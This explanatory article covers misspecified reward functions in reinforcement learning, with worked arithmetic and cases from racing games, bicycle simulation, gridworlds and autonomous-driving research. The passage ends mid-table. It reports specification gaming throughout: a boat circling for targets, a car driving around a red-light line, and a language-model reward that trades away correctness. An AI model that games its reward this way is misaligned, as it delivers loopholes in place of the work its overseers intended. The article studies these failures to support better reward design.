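# Misspecified rewards in hand-designed environments: cases, and how learned reward features expose them

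## What a hand-written reward says about trade-offs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Reward is a number the agent receives from its environment after each action. The environment is usually a simulator of something like a race track, a road network or a patient with diabetes. Designers commonly write the reward formula by hand, as a weighted sum of a few measured quantities such as distance covered and crashes. The formula that comes with a simulator or benchmark is called its environment reward.

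A reward is misspecified when it ranks some outcomes differently from the people whose wishes it is meant to represent. Researchers have documented such rewards in racing games, driving research, traffic and health simulations, and robotics. One way to find them is to fit a second reward to people's judgments and check where it differs from the first.

### From single rewards to whole runs

At each time step the agent observes the state of the environment, takes an action, arrives in a new state and receives a reward. The rule by which it picks actions is its policy. One run, written down as a sequence of states and actions, is a trajectory, and the sum of the rewards along it is the return. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, give the usual formula:

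$$G(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t \, r_{t+1}$$

Here τ is the trajectory and γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1. Values of γ below 1 give later rewards less weight. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

Discounting can change which behaviour is best. Driving agents often act ten times a second. Knox calculates in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* that at that rate, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward 23 seconds away counts for a tenth of its value and one 46 seconds away for a hundredth. A collision a minute ahead therefore has almost no weight. He advises leaving discounting out of the definition of any task that has an end, even if the learning algorithm uses it internally.

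The trade-offs also depend on when the task ends. Many tasks stop when the agent reaches a goal or crashes, and the agent receives no reward after that. A crash therefore adds its penalty and removes whatever reward the agent could still have received. If that remaining reward would have been negative, crashing early can give a higher total. For example, with −1 per second and −10 for a crash, an agent thirty seconds from its destination loses 30 by driving on and about 10 by crashing at once.

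### Weights as exchange rates

A linear reward has the form

$$r = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots + w_n f_n$$

Each $f$ is a reward feature, a measured quantity such as metres gained in this step or whether the vehicle crashed, and each $w$ is the weight on that feature. Without discounting, a trajectory's return is the sum of each feature's total multiplied by its weight.

If a driving reward gives +1 per metre and −10 per crash, a 100-metre run that ends in a crash returns 90, while a careful 85-metre run returns 85. The run with the crash scores higher because a crash increases the return whenever it gains the agent more than ten extra metres. The designer may have meant only that crashes are bad, but choosing a penalty of −10 also set how much extra distance outweighs a crash.

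The price is the trade-off ratio, one weight divided by another. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, define it this way and illustrate it with a software assistant that books a flight. Four flights are on offer, and the reward has a negative weight on each dollar and another on each hour. Dividing the hour weight by the dollar weight gives the price of an hour, and the price settles the choice:

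| Flight | Best when an hour costs |
|---|---|
| 1 dollar, 9 hours | less than 0.25 dollars |
| 2 dollars, 5 hours | 0.25 to 1.33 dollars |
| 6 dollars, 2 hours | 1.33 to 3 dollars |
| 9 dollars, 1 hour | more than 3 dollars |

A wrong ratio can be harmless in one environment and harmful in another. A designer who sets the price at 4 dollars when the traveller's own figure is 40 has made a tenfold error, but nobody will notice it with these four flights. If the options also include a 20-dollar flight that takes half an hour, the error determines which flight is booked.

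Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes none of this. At +100 per metre and −1,000 per crash, the two runs above return 9,000 and 8,500, in the same order as before. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that positive scaling never changes the ordering of trajectories by return. Adding a constant to the reward for every step, however, can change the best policy. In a maze with −1 per step until the agent reaches the exit, the best policy is to take the shortest path. If 2 is added to each step, every step earns +1 and the best policy is never to leave. Scaling can also matter in practice, because some learning algorithms clip large rewards. Knox gives the example of a reward of −1,000,000 for a collision and +1 for arriving. Clipping rewards to the range from −1 to 1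 makes the penalty for a collision the same size as the reward for arriving.

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) argue that reward weights are hard to set because fuel, fines, lost time and frightened passengers are measured in different units, with no obvious way to convert between them. They suggest expressing everything in money, and note that some conversions already exist. In 2020, for example, the US Department of Transportation put the value of a statistical life, which it uses to price small reductions in the risk of death, at 11.6 million dollars. They also doubt that a weighted sum is always the right form for a reward. If success means both arriving and not colliding, no amount of progress should make up for a collision, but in a linear reward enough progress always does.

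The same weakness occurs in language model training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from that work, describes a reward that adds terms for correct answers and grounding, and subtracts penalties for cost, redundancy and the number of actions. The other terms count whether or not the answer is correct, so the model can give up some correctness and recover the lost reward through them.

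### A bad reward or a bad learner

Bad behaviour can come from a bad reward or from an agent that failed to learn. To tell which, Knox and colleagues propose taking a trajectory with the undesirable behaviour, changing it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and comparing the two returns. If the original trajectory has the higher return, the reward is at fault. If its return is lower, the agent failed to learn behaviour that the reward favours, so the learning algorithm is the place to look.

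We can test a reward for misspecification without training an agent, by adding up the rewards for two outcomes and checking whether the one we prefer scores higher. In Knox's lecture, a car earns +1 for each of four stretches of road and then −1 for crashing, a return of +3. A car that stays parked earns 0. The reward is misspecified if we would rather the car stay parked.

The teaching tool in *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) shows how easily the two failures can be mistaken for each other. Its five-by-five grid has a goal worth +10, eight steps from the start, and two pits, the nearer one four steps away. Each step before the end carries a penalty of 0.1. Falling into a pit ends the run, and students can edit the reward for doing so. The agent ended up in a pit in all ten training runs with that reward at +5, and in all ten with it at +20.

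Comparing discounted returns distinguishes an agent that has failed to learn from one that has correctly optimized a bad reward. At γ = 0.95, the path to the goal returns 6.38. When the pit's reward is +5, heading for it returns only about 4.0, so an agent that does this is not maximizing its reward. It learned to do so because it kept falling into the nearby pit before it had found the goal. When the pit's reward is +20, heading for it returns 16.86 and is the optimal policy. The pit becomes the better choice when its reward exceeds 7.774. Jueng acknowledges first misreading the +5 case as an agent exploiting its reward.

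That threshold depends partly on discounting. Without discounting, the goal path returns 9.3 and the pit path returns the pit's reward minus 0.3, so the pit path has the higher return only if the pit's reward is above 9.6. A pit reward of +9 is therefore a misspecification at γ = 0.95 but harmless at γ = 1, even though the reward weights are the same.

Rewards rank gambles as well as certain outcomes, so a reward can order outcomes sensibly and still set a bad trade-off between them. Knox gives a successful drive a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50, which is the order most people would choose. But a policy that succeeds nine times in ten and crashes once has an expected return of 4, which is higher than the return for staying parked. Driving has the higher expected return whenever the crash rate is below one in six trips.

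A reward that ranks even one pair of trajectories in the wrong order is flawed, though one pair does not measure how serious the flaw is. Ranking a pair correctly does not rule out errors on other pairs.

### Three ways for a proxy to go wrong

The agent trains on the proxy reward, and the true reward states what the designer wants. Often nobody has written the true reward down, so people's judgments have to stand in for it. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine faulty proxies and found that more capable agents often scored higher on the proxy and lower on the true reward. They sort the faults into three kinds.

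Misweighting means that the proxy and true rewards contain the same features but give them different weights. Suppose a taxi company would give up twenty metres of progress to spare its passengers one hard stop, but the hand-written reward penalizes a hard stop only as much as losing two metres. The agent will then brake hard whenever doing so gains it more than two metres.

In an ontological error, the designer has the right concept but measures it by the wrong quantity. Suppose a company wants a comfortable ride and measures comfort by how often the car brakes. An agent can keep that count low by swerving around obstacles, without making the ride more comfortable.

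A scope error is a good measure applied to too small a domain. If the company penalises passing too close to cyclists but records close passes only on main roads, the agent gets no penalty for passing too close on side streets.

These three kinds of misspecification overlap. Leaving out a feature is equivalent to giving it a weight of zero, so an omission could count as extreme misweighting. Pan and colleagues classify one such omission, an epidemic reward that ignores political cost, as ontological. The distinction is still useful because a misweighted reward can be fixed by changing its weights, while fixing the other two kinds requires a new measurement.

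### Fitting the weights to preferences

Few people can say how many metres a crash is worth. Most can watch two drives and say which was better. Such judgments are preference data, and the usual way to turn them into weights is the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the chance of preferring trajectory A to trajectory B depend on the difference in their returns:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{G(A)}}{e^{G(A)} + e^{G(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(G(A) - G(B))}}$$

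The model gives two clips with equal returns the same one-half probability of being preferred, and a clip whose return is higher by 1 a probability of 73%. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used the model in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* to train agents on Atari games and simulated robots. They compare it to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points predicts who wins. They left discounting out of the formula and assumed that people answer at random a tenth of the time, because human raters still make mistakes when the better clip is obvious. This assumption keeps the predicted probability from exceeding 95%.

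For a linear reward only the differences in feature totals enter the formula, as Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, show. Fitting then means choosing the weights that make the recorded answers as probable as possible, by minimising the cross-entropy loss

$$L = -\sum \big( y \log P(A \succ B) + (1 - y) \log P(B \succ A) \big)$$

where the sum runs over all comparisons and $y$ is 1 if the person chose A and 0 if the person chose B. A confident wrong prediction costs a great deal, a confident right one almost nothing.

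If the earlier driving reward measures distance in tens of metres, the weights become +1 for distance and −1 for a crash, so a crash still cancels ten metres of distance. Drive A covers 60 metres safely and returns 6. Drive B covers 80 metres, crashes, and returns 8 − 1 = 7. A person prefers A, but the model had assigned that preference a probability of 0.27, for a loss of 1.31.

One step of gradient descent changes each weight by the learning rate (say 0.1), times the gap between 1 and the probability the model gave the person's answer (1 − 0.27 = 0.73), times the difference in that feature between A and B. The distance weight changes by 0.1 × 0.73 × (6 − 8), from 1 to 0.85. The crash weight changes by 0.1 × 0.73 × (0 − 1), from −1 to −1.07. The probability of the person's answer rises to 0.35, the loss falls to 1.06, and a crash now cancels out the reward for 12.6 metres instead of ten.

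More steps further increase the distance needed to offset a crash. Taken at face value, the answer implies that this distance is greater than B's 20-metre lead. A preference for 900 metres with a crash over 100 metres without one would cap it at 800 metres. Shi and Knox (2026) base the design procedure in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* on this kind of narrowing. The designer lists the objectives, chooses measurable terms for them, then poses preference questions until the region of weights that fits all the answers is as small as needed.

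The fitted weights can then be compared with the designer's. If the designer's penalty for a crash is equivalent to ten metres and the fitted penalty is equivalent to 300, the disagreement is easy to see and discuss because both are expressed in metres. Muslimani and colleagues make this comparison for a racing simulator. They also use the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), a score from −1 to 1 that measures how well a reward's ranking agrees with a person's.

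Fitted and hand-written rewards should be compared by the ratios between their weights. Under Bradley-Terry, the overall size of the weights reflects how consistent the answers are. Multiplying all the weights by ten turns a lead of 1 into a lead of 10, which raises a 73% prediction to near certainty without reordering any pair. A fitted crash weight of −5 therefore can't be meaningfully compared with a designer's −10 without the distance weights.

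A gap between the ratios is also only as reliable as the data used to fit the weights. If every crash in the comparisons happened at high speed, the fit cannot separate a dislike of crashing from a dislike of speeding, and it may put the weight for one on the other. The fit can also change only the weights of the features it is given. For the taxi company that counts braking, it might well reduce the weight on braking, but it would not add a measure of swerving.

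## Boats and bicycles that circle for progress rewards

### The boat race

CoastRunners is a boat-racing computer game. Most people understand the goal as finishing the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but players earn points by hitting targets along the route, and the score does not directly reward progress. OpenAI's blog post *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, 2016) describes an agent the company trained on that score.

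The designers had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games, assuming that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its circles to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored 20% more on average than human players, and more than a boat can score by completing the course normally.

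The assumption was reasonable for human players. Someone who drives around the course hits targets along the way, so score and progress tend to rise together. In the lagoon, however, the targets reappeared, so a boat could hit them repeatedly and gain points without getting any further. The learning algorithm worked correctly, since circling earned more reward than racing.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a miniature boat race in its set of simple test environments. A track of eight squares runs around a wall, and four of the squares carry arrows pointing clockwise. Each step costs 1, and entering an arrow square in the direction of its arrow earns 3. A full lap therefore returns 12 − 8 = 4. Stepping on and off a single arrow square four times also takes eight steps and returns 4, so the agent has no incentive to prefer laps. A second score, hidden from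 the agent, measures net clockwise progress and stays at zero if the agent steps back and forth. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) trained its well-behaved agents for this track on the hidden score, because an agent trained on the visible reward learns to step back and forth on its own.

### The bicycle

The same thing had happened eighteen years earlier. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. An agent rewarded only on arrival may ride for a very long time before it learns anything. A common remedy is reward shaping, giving extra reward for steps that look helpful. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not penalise it for driving away.

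The agent rode its bicycle in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It earned reward on the part of each circle where it approached the goal and received no penalty on the part where it moved away. Riding in circles of a certain radius is also very stable.

Retellings sometimes obscure why the bicycle circled. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes it as earning reward for moving near the goal. In the original account, the bicycle circled the start and earned reward for moving in the right direction, which an agent can do at any distance from the goal. The same paper also describes a soccer robot that earned reward for touching the ball and learned to stand beside it and vibrate.

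### When circling beats finishing

The boat and the bicycle both collected reward on one part of a loop and lost none of it on the rest, so each lap brought the agent back to where it started with more reward.

Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives a version small enough to calculate by hand. Four squares in a row lead to a goal. The step into the goal has a reward of 100, and every other step has a reward of −1. To encourage the agent, the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each forward step along the row. A forward step now has a reward of 2 and a backward step still has a reward of −1, so the agent gains 1 by stepping back and then forward again. Without discounting, the agent can repeat this until it has collected more than any reward at the goal, so the best policy is to keep stepping back and forth and never reach the goal.

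With discounting, it depends on the size of the bonus. Suppose the agent stands on the last square before the goal and the discount factor γ is 0.99. Finishing at once returns 100. Going back and forth once and then finishing returns

$$-1 + 0.99 \times 2 + 0.99^2 \times 100 = 0.98 + 98.01 = 98.99$$

The loop earns 0.98, but delaying the prize by two steps loses 1.99, so the agent should finish. If the bonus is 5, the loop earns −1 + 0.99 × 4 = 2.96, which is more than the 1.99 lost to the delay. After the loop, the agent is on the same square with the same choice, so if one loop is worth taking, the next one is too, and the agent never finishes.

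In general, let a loop take $L$ steps and earn a discounted total of $c$, and let finishing from the same spot be worth $G$. Circling wins when

$$c > (1 - \gamma^L)\, G$$

Here the threshold is 1.99, and the bonus reaches it at about 4.02.

| Bonus per forward step | One loop earns | Circling forever returns | Finishing at once returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.98 | 49.2 | 100 |
| 4 | 1.97 | 99.0 | 100 |
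| 5 | 2.96 | 148.7 | 100 |

Even a loop with a small reward can keep the agent from the goal. At γ = 0.99, a two-step loop needs to yield only 2% of the value of finishing per lap, and a twenty-step loop 18%. A designer could easily think a bonus of 5 too small to matter beside a prize of 100. Weaker discounting lowers the threshold further. At γ = 0.999, a two-step loop needs only 0.2% of the prize, and the original bonus of 3 is again enough to keep the agent from the goal.

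Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested a bonus like the bicycle's on two small navigation tasks, one with a wall and one with a strip of lava. The agent earned reward for reducing its straight-line distance to the goal and lost nothing for moving away. They calculate that shuttling between two neighbouring squares, which takes six actions including the turns, earns up to about 2.0 in discounted reward, roughly as much as reaching the goal. None of the 20 training runs learned either task, and the trained agents looped in almost every episode. Agents trained without the bonus reached the goal in 100% of test episodes on the wall task and 76% on the lava task.

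One fix is to reward each piece of progress only once. *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018) gave an agent early rewards within 200 metres of its destination, but only once at each location and only when the agent was getting closer. This stops the agent from repeatedly collecting rewards around the goal, though a longer route can still earn slightly more than a shorter one.

### Shaping that cancels around a loop

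Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*, the paper that Klassen's slides present, found a more general repair. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which might be higher for states nearer the goal. The shaping reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is then

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\, \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Ignoring the discount, the agent gains the rise in potential when it moves forward and loses the same amount when it moves back. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding such a reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. They also proved that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy optimal in some environment, so a designer must know more about the environment to rule this out. Skalse and colleagues later worked out the full set of reward changes that preserve the optimal policies for a known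 task.

We can see why it works by adding up the discounted shaping rewards along a trajectory of three steps:

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big) + \gamma^2\big(\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\big) = \gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_0)$$

On a trajectory of any length, the potential of each intermediate state is added once and subtracted once, so only the potentials of the first and last states remain. If the designer sets the potential of every final state to zero, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$ whatever route the agent takes. The returns of all completed trajectories from the same start therefore change by the same amount, and their ranking stays the same.

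In the row of squares, Klassen's potentials are 0, 3, 6 and 9. If the goal's potential is 0 and γ is 0.99 again, stepping back from the last square gives a shaping reward of 0.99 × 6 − 9 = −3.06, and stepping forward again gives 0.99 × 9 − 6 = 2.91. With discounting, these add up to −0.18, so the agent no longer gains shaping reward by circling.

The small remainder also cancels once the agent finishes. Entering the goal now gives a shaping reward of −9, and a loop delays that penalty by two steps, which raises the return by 0.18. Looping once before finishing therefore lowers the return by 3.98 with or without shaping, from 91 to 87.02 with it and from 100 to 96.02 without it.

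Many learning algorithms keep an estimate of how much reward will follow each action in each state. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003) that, given the same experience, an agent with potential-based shaping makes exactly the same updates as an agent without it whose starting estimates are higher by each state's potential. The potential therefore acts as an initial guess about which states are good, and experience can correct it.

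### What the theorem does not repair

The theorem is about which policies are best, but an agent may still fail to find them. In the lava task, Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tried the straight-line distance in its potential-based form. The potentials were negative before the end of the episode and zero at the end, so an agent that ended the episode by stepping into the lava earned an immediate shaping reward. Over a whole episode, the shaping gives dying no advantage over reaching the goal. Early in training, however, 53% of episodes ended in the lava, compared with 23% without shaping, and the agents learned no faster. A potential based on the shortest path around the lava did speed up learning.

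Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policies of the reward it is added to, even if that reward is wrong. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes the targets in the boat race CoastRunners as a shaping reward that was not potential-based and so changed the optimal policy to going in circles. That description fits if finishing quickly is the true reward and the targets are hints. But the agent trained on the game's score, which counted the targets. Suppose OpenAI had kept that score and added a potential-based bonus for progress around the course. If circling in the lagoon was optimal before, the theorem guarantees that it would have stayed optimal.

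The bicycle's reward was easier to fix than the boat's because reaching the goal was the right aim and only the bonus was wrong. A bonus of the form $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ would have removed the incentive to circle. Fixing the boat's reward would have meant writing a reward for finishing and deciding how much the targets should count relative to it. A designer can use the theorem only after separating the true reward from the hints, and published rewards often mix the two. Knox and colleagues found shaping in 13 of 19 papers on autonomous driving.

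### What a few comparisons would have shown

OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of feedback on the agent's runs might have kept it from going in circles, though the post reports no test of this. Almost anyone who understands the game as a race would prefer a completed race to a run spent circling in the lagoon. The lagoon run gets the higher score, so asking one person to compare the two would have exposed the misspecification.

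The person's answer also gives a minimum size for the error. Suppose the completed race scores 100 points and the lagoon run scores 120. If the reward is the score plus a term for finishing, preferring the race implies that finishing is worth more than 20 points, though the game gave no points for finishing itself. If the person still prefers the race when a longer lagoon run scores 200, finishing must be worth more than 100.

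This depends on which runs people compare. In ordinary races, the boats that hit more targets would mostly be the ones that got further, so people's choices might well agree with the score. The clips have to include the boat circling in the lagoon, which in practice probably means asking for judgments after the agent has started to circle. The fitted reward also needs a feature that measures finishing or progress. If the target count is its only feature, a positive weight ranks circling above completing the race, and a negative weight teaches the boat to avoid targets.

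OpenAI also suggested having the agent imitate human players, nearly all of whom would try to complete the course, or infer from many similar games that races are for finishing. It warned that the second method can teach the agent the wrong lesson. An agent that has played many racing games with a small penalty for leaving the road might conclude that leaving the road matters little even when the stakes are higher. Krakovna and colleagues point out that human feedback has risks too, because an agent can exploit errors in a reward learned from it.

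Hatgis-Kessell and Bhamidipaty (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the designer's hand-written reward and use preferences to learn a correction, which they add to the reward for particular transitions between states. Correcting a few transitions may be enough. In the boat race, cancelling the points for the three lagoon targets would have removed the reward for circling there, though not necessarily for other loops like it. On benchmarks with known reward problems, their method produced good policies with substantially fewer preferences than learning a reward from scratch required.

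## Driving rewards that prefer a crash

The boat and the bicycle never finished because circling earned more reward. In research on self-driving cars, the collision penalty is often so small that a trip ending in a crash earns more reward than not setting out. Knox and colleagues found this fault in most of the published driving rewards they could check.

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten of them in detail. Only one of the ten fully stated its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending a run. For the other nine, they had to ask the researchers for the missing details.

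### A wrecked car and a parked one

Knox and colleagues compare a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. They presume that any reasonable set of stakeholders would choose the parked car. Collisions appear impossible in one of the ten tasks, but seven of the other nine rewards give the crash a higher return than the parked car.

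| Task | Crash halfway | Parked | Completed trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| City driving, original CARLA reward | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| City driving from camera images | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| City driving with traffic lights | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| City driving with a motion planner | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| Roundabout | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Highway with overtaking | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
| Car-racing game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
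| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

These returns are undiscounted and assume the car incurs no needless penalties before it crashes. Where a paper gave too little information to estimate trip length, Knox and colleagues assumed one kilometre. For the crowd task, they print a crash return of −515.71, which omits the part of the penalty that grows with speed. The table uses the full penalty, which is the one that fits their later figures.

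In several of the seven reward functions, crashing halfway earns almost exactly half as much as completing the trip, because the penalty for the collision is close to zero. The original reward for CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gives 1 point per metre of progress. Knox and colleagues list its damage term as −0.00002 times the damage, where damage ranges from 0 to 1. Wrecking the car therefore subtracts as much as losing a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. Ending up entirely in the wrong lane subtracts 2 points, 100,000 times as much.

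A reward can favor a crash mainly because of terms other than the collision penalty. In the motion-planner reward, a parked car loses points every second for failing to move at the desired speed, which brings its return to −3,711. A collision subtracts 50 points, and that penalty would have to exceed 3,900 for the parked car to have a higher return than the car that crashes.

Two of the seven rewards deserve some leniency. One is for a racing game, which, as Knox and colleagues point out, should not be held to the safety standards of a public road. The other is for a highway task in which the car is not allowed to drive slower than 40 km/h, so "parked" means that the car is not sent out at all.

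### How many kilometres per crash

The intersection and crowd rewards pass this test, since both rank a certain crash below staying parked. But a car that sets out will usually arrive and sometimes crash, so Knox and colleagues also calculate how often it may crash before the reward ranks driving below staying parked. They look for the indifference point, the probability $p$ of completing the trip at which driving and parking have the same expected return:

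$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{completed}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{G(\text{parked}) - G(\text{crash})}{G(\text{completed}) - G(\text{crash})}$$

Suppose a reward gives +1 per kilometre and −100 per crash, and the trip is 20 km long. A completed trip returns 20, a crash halfway returns 10 − 100 = −90, and a parked car returns 0. Then $p$ = 90/110 = 0.82, so driving has the higher expected return as long as the car completes more than 82% of its trips. At exactly that rate it completes 4.5 trips for every crash, and the trip with the crash covers another half:

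$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p} + 0.5\right) \times 20 = (4.5 + 0.5) \times 20 = 100 \text{ km per crash}$$

The result equals the trade-off ratio, 100 points per crash divided by 1 point per kilometre. For a 40 km trip, $p$ falls to 0.67, but the distance per crash is still 100 km. When a parked car scores 0 and the reward counts only distance and crashes, dividing the two weights gives the distance per crash at which driving scores the same as staying parked. The fuller calculation is needed when the reward also includes a bonus for arriving or a penalty for each second.

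One crash every 0.11 km is acceptable under the intersection reward, and one every 1.02 km under the crowd reward. For comparison, Knox and colleagues took the rate of police-reported collisions for American drivers aged 16 and 17, and multiplied it by 37 to estimate the rate for drunk drivers of that age. American law lets people of that age drive but forbids drunk driving, so the two rates very roughly bound the risk that American society accepts.

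None of the nine rewards requires safer driving than the drunk teenager's. Even the strictest, the crowd reward, would favour driving for a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as the teenager. That puts the teenager at roughly 2,000 km per collision. The example reward above, at 100 km per crash, favours driving even at about twenty times the teenager's crash rate. Its penalty would have to rise from 100 to about 2,000 to match the teenager's rate.

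Crashes per kilometre is a harsh measure for these two tasks, because the trips are only 20 and 40 metres long and consist entirely of hazards, while most human driving is much less eventful. Even counted per trip, though, the crash rates that are acceptable under these rewards would be unacceptable on a real street, at one in six crossings for the intersection reward and one in 26 trips for the crowd reward.

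### Whether a heavier penalty keeps the car parked

Designers have a practical reason to keep the crash penalty low. An untrained agent crashes constantly. If the penalty is high, the agent may correctly learn that, at its current skill, it earns more reward by staying still than by driving, and so never get the practice it needs to improve.

Knox and colleagues answer that how large a crash penalty can be before a car stops driving depends on how well it drives at the time. With +1 per kilometre, an agent that crashes once per kilometre gains from driving only if the crash penalty is less than 1. An agent that crashes once every 100 km will still drive with a penalty of 99. No single low penalty suits the whole of training, and the true reward should not change as the agent improves. They suggest setting the true penalty at the level people want, starting training with a much smaller one,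 and raising it step by step to the true value by the end. They also suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well. They did not test either suggestion and list doing so as future work.

Experiments do produce cars that barely move, but the collision penalty is not always the cause. *DriveMind* (2025) compared several earlier rewards and found that agents trained on one that only penalised collisions settled at near-zero speed. That reward gives nothing for progress, so a parked car already gets the highest possible return, and better training would not have made the agents drive. Another reward in the comparison combined safety penalties with a small constant bonus. The penalties dominated, so the driving was comfortable but often overcautious. This is closer to the objection, although caution could also be the best policy under that reward.

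### Shaping and the other checks

Knox and colleagues propose eight sanity checks, including comparing the crash with the parked car and calculating the indifference point. Another is to look for reward shaping that could change which policy is best. Designers clearly rewarded or penalised ways of driving instead of outcomes in 13 of the 19 papers, arguably did so in two more, and did not in the other four. They penalised leaving the centre of the lane, changing lanes, turning the steering wheel and, in one case, having the turn signal on. In one paper, they rewarded overtaking.

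Such hints can encourage bad driving. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages the car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. In the racing-game study, the cars did not take the best line through bends, partly because the reward kept them in the middle of the track. Eight of the ten papers studied in detail used shaping. None of the eight separated it from the true reward or discussed a guarantee such as the one for potential-based shaping.

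Another check is to look for loopholes, which are patterns of bad behaviour in trained agents that the reward encourages. Knox and colleagues saw no catastrophic ones in the driving papers, perhaps because designers notice those and adjust the reward until they disappear. A later example comes from *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026), which trained cars on a map of the Estonian city of Tartu. The simulator represented a red light as a line across the lane entering the intersection, and the reward penalised cars for crossing it. Some cars swung into the oncoming lane and drove around the line. The team inspected 110 red-light violations from tests in CARLA, and attributed about 16% to this trick and most of the rest to a difference in how CARLA and the training simulator define a violation.

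*An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a similar problem with a penalty for failing to brake within a fixed distance of a red light or crossing. The car stopped too early when the distance was long, but a shorter distance let it get past without incurring the penalty, and it learned to break the rules.

Unsafe shaping, a wrong ranking, a wrong tolerance for risk and a loophole are all faults in the reward. Knox and colleagues treat their other four checks as warnings:

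- The reward omits something people care about, such as the passengers' comfort.
- It counts the same thing twice, for example by charging for collisions and also for the repairs they cause.
- The designer tuned it by trial and error until the agent behaved well.
- The published description leaves out part of the task.

### Crashing to end the run

Most of these driving tasks end at a collision, so a car can score higher by crashing when the rest of the run would only lose points. The roundabout reward subtracts 1 point per second and 10 points for a collision. A run can last 50 seconds, so a stuck car scores higher by crashing than by waiting more than ten seconds.

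Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, give the example of an obstacle that blocks the road. A human driver would wait until it cleared, but an agent that loses points for lack of progress may drive into it, because the total penalty for a long wait can exceed the penalty for a collision.

Raising the collision penalty increases how long a wait must be before crashing scores higher. If waiting loses $c$ points per second and a collision loses $C$, then without discounting, a collision loses fewer points than any wait longer than $C/c$ seconds. The crowd reward subtracts 1 point per second and just over 500 for a collision when the car is barely moving. If nothing else ended the run, a blocked car would score higher by nudging the obstacle than by waiting much more than eight minutes. At a walking pace of 1.35 metres per second, a collision loses about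 2,300 points, so hitting the obstacle scores higher only if the wait would exceed about 39 minutes.

Discounting limits the total penalty for waiting. Waiting forever at a penalty of $c$ per step adds up to $c/(1-\gamma)$, so waiting is always better than crashing if the collision penalty is larger than that. In the roundabout task, the agent decides every 0.4 seconds, with a waiting penalty of 0.4 per decision and γ = 0.99. The limit is therefore 40, well above the collision penalty of 10.

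A penalty for running out of time also makes crashing more attractive. Suppose the designer of the 20 km example adds a penalty of 20. The parked car's return is now −20, $p$ falls from 0.82 to 0.64, and driving earns as much as parking at one crash every 45 km instead of one every 100.

For this reason Abouelazm and colleagues end a run at the time limit without any penalty. They also make the collision penalty depend on speed, from 25 points near standstill to 50 at full speed, and add a risk penalty that applies before any collision happens. At each step the agent loses points for being too close to another vehicle or an obstacle. Part of this penalty uses a fixed clearance, and part uses a clearance that depends on how fast both vehicles are moving. Behind another car, the second clearance is

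$$r = v\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v + a\rho)^2}{2b} - \frac{v_{\text{other}}^2}{2b_{\text{other}}}$$

Here the agent, moving at speed $v$, accelerates at rate $a$ for a reaction time $\rho$ and then brakes gently at rate $b$, while the car ahead brakes as hard as it can at rate $b_{\text{other}}$. With the settings used, an agent following a car at 4 metres per second, with both moving at the same speed, needs a gap of about 4.7 metres, and one approaching a stationary obstacle needs 5.7 metres.

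They trained agents in CARLA and tested them at unfamiliar intersections without traffic lights. The table compares their reward with and without the risk penalty.

| Traffic density | Collisions | Left the road | Arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
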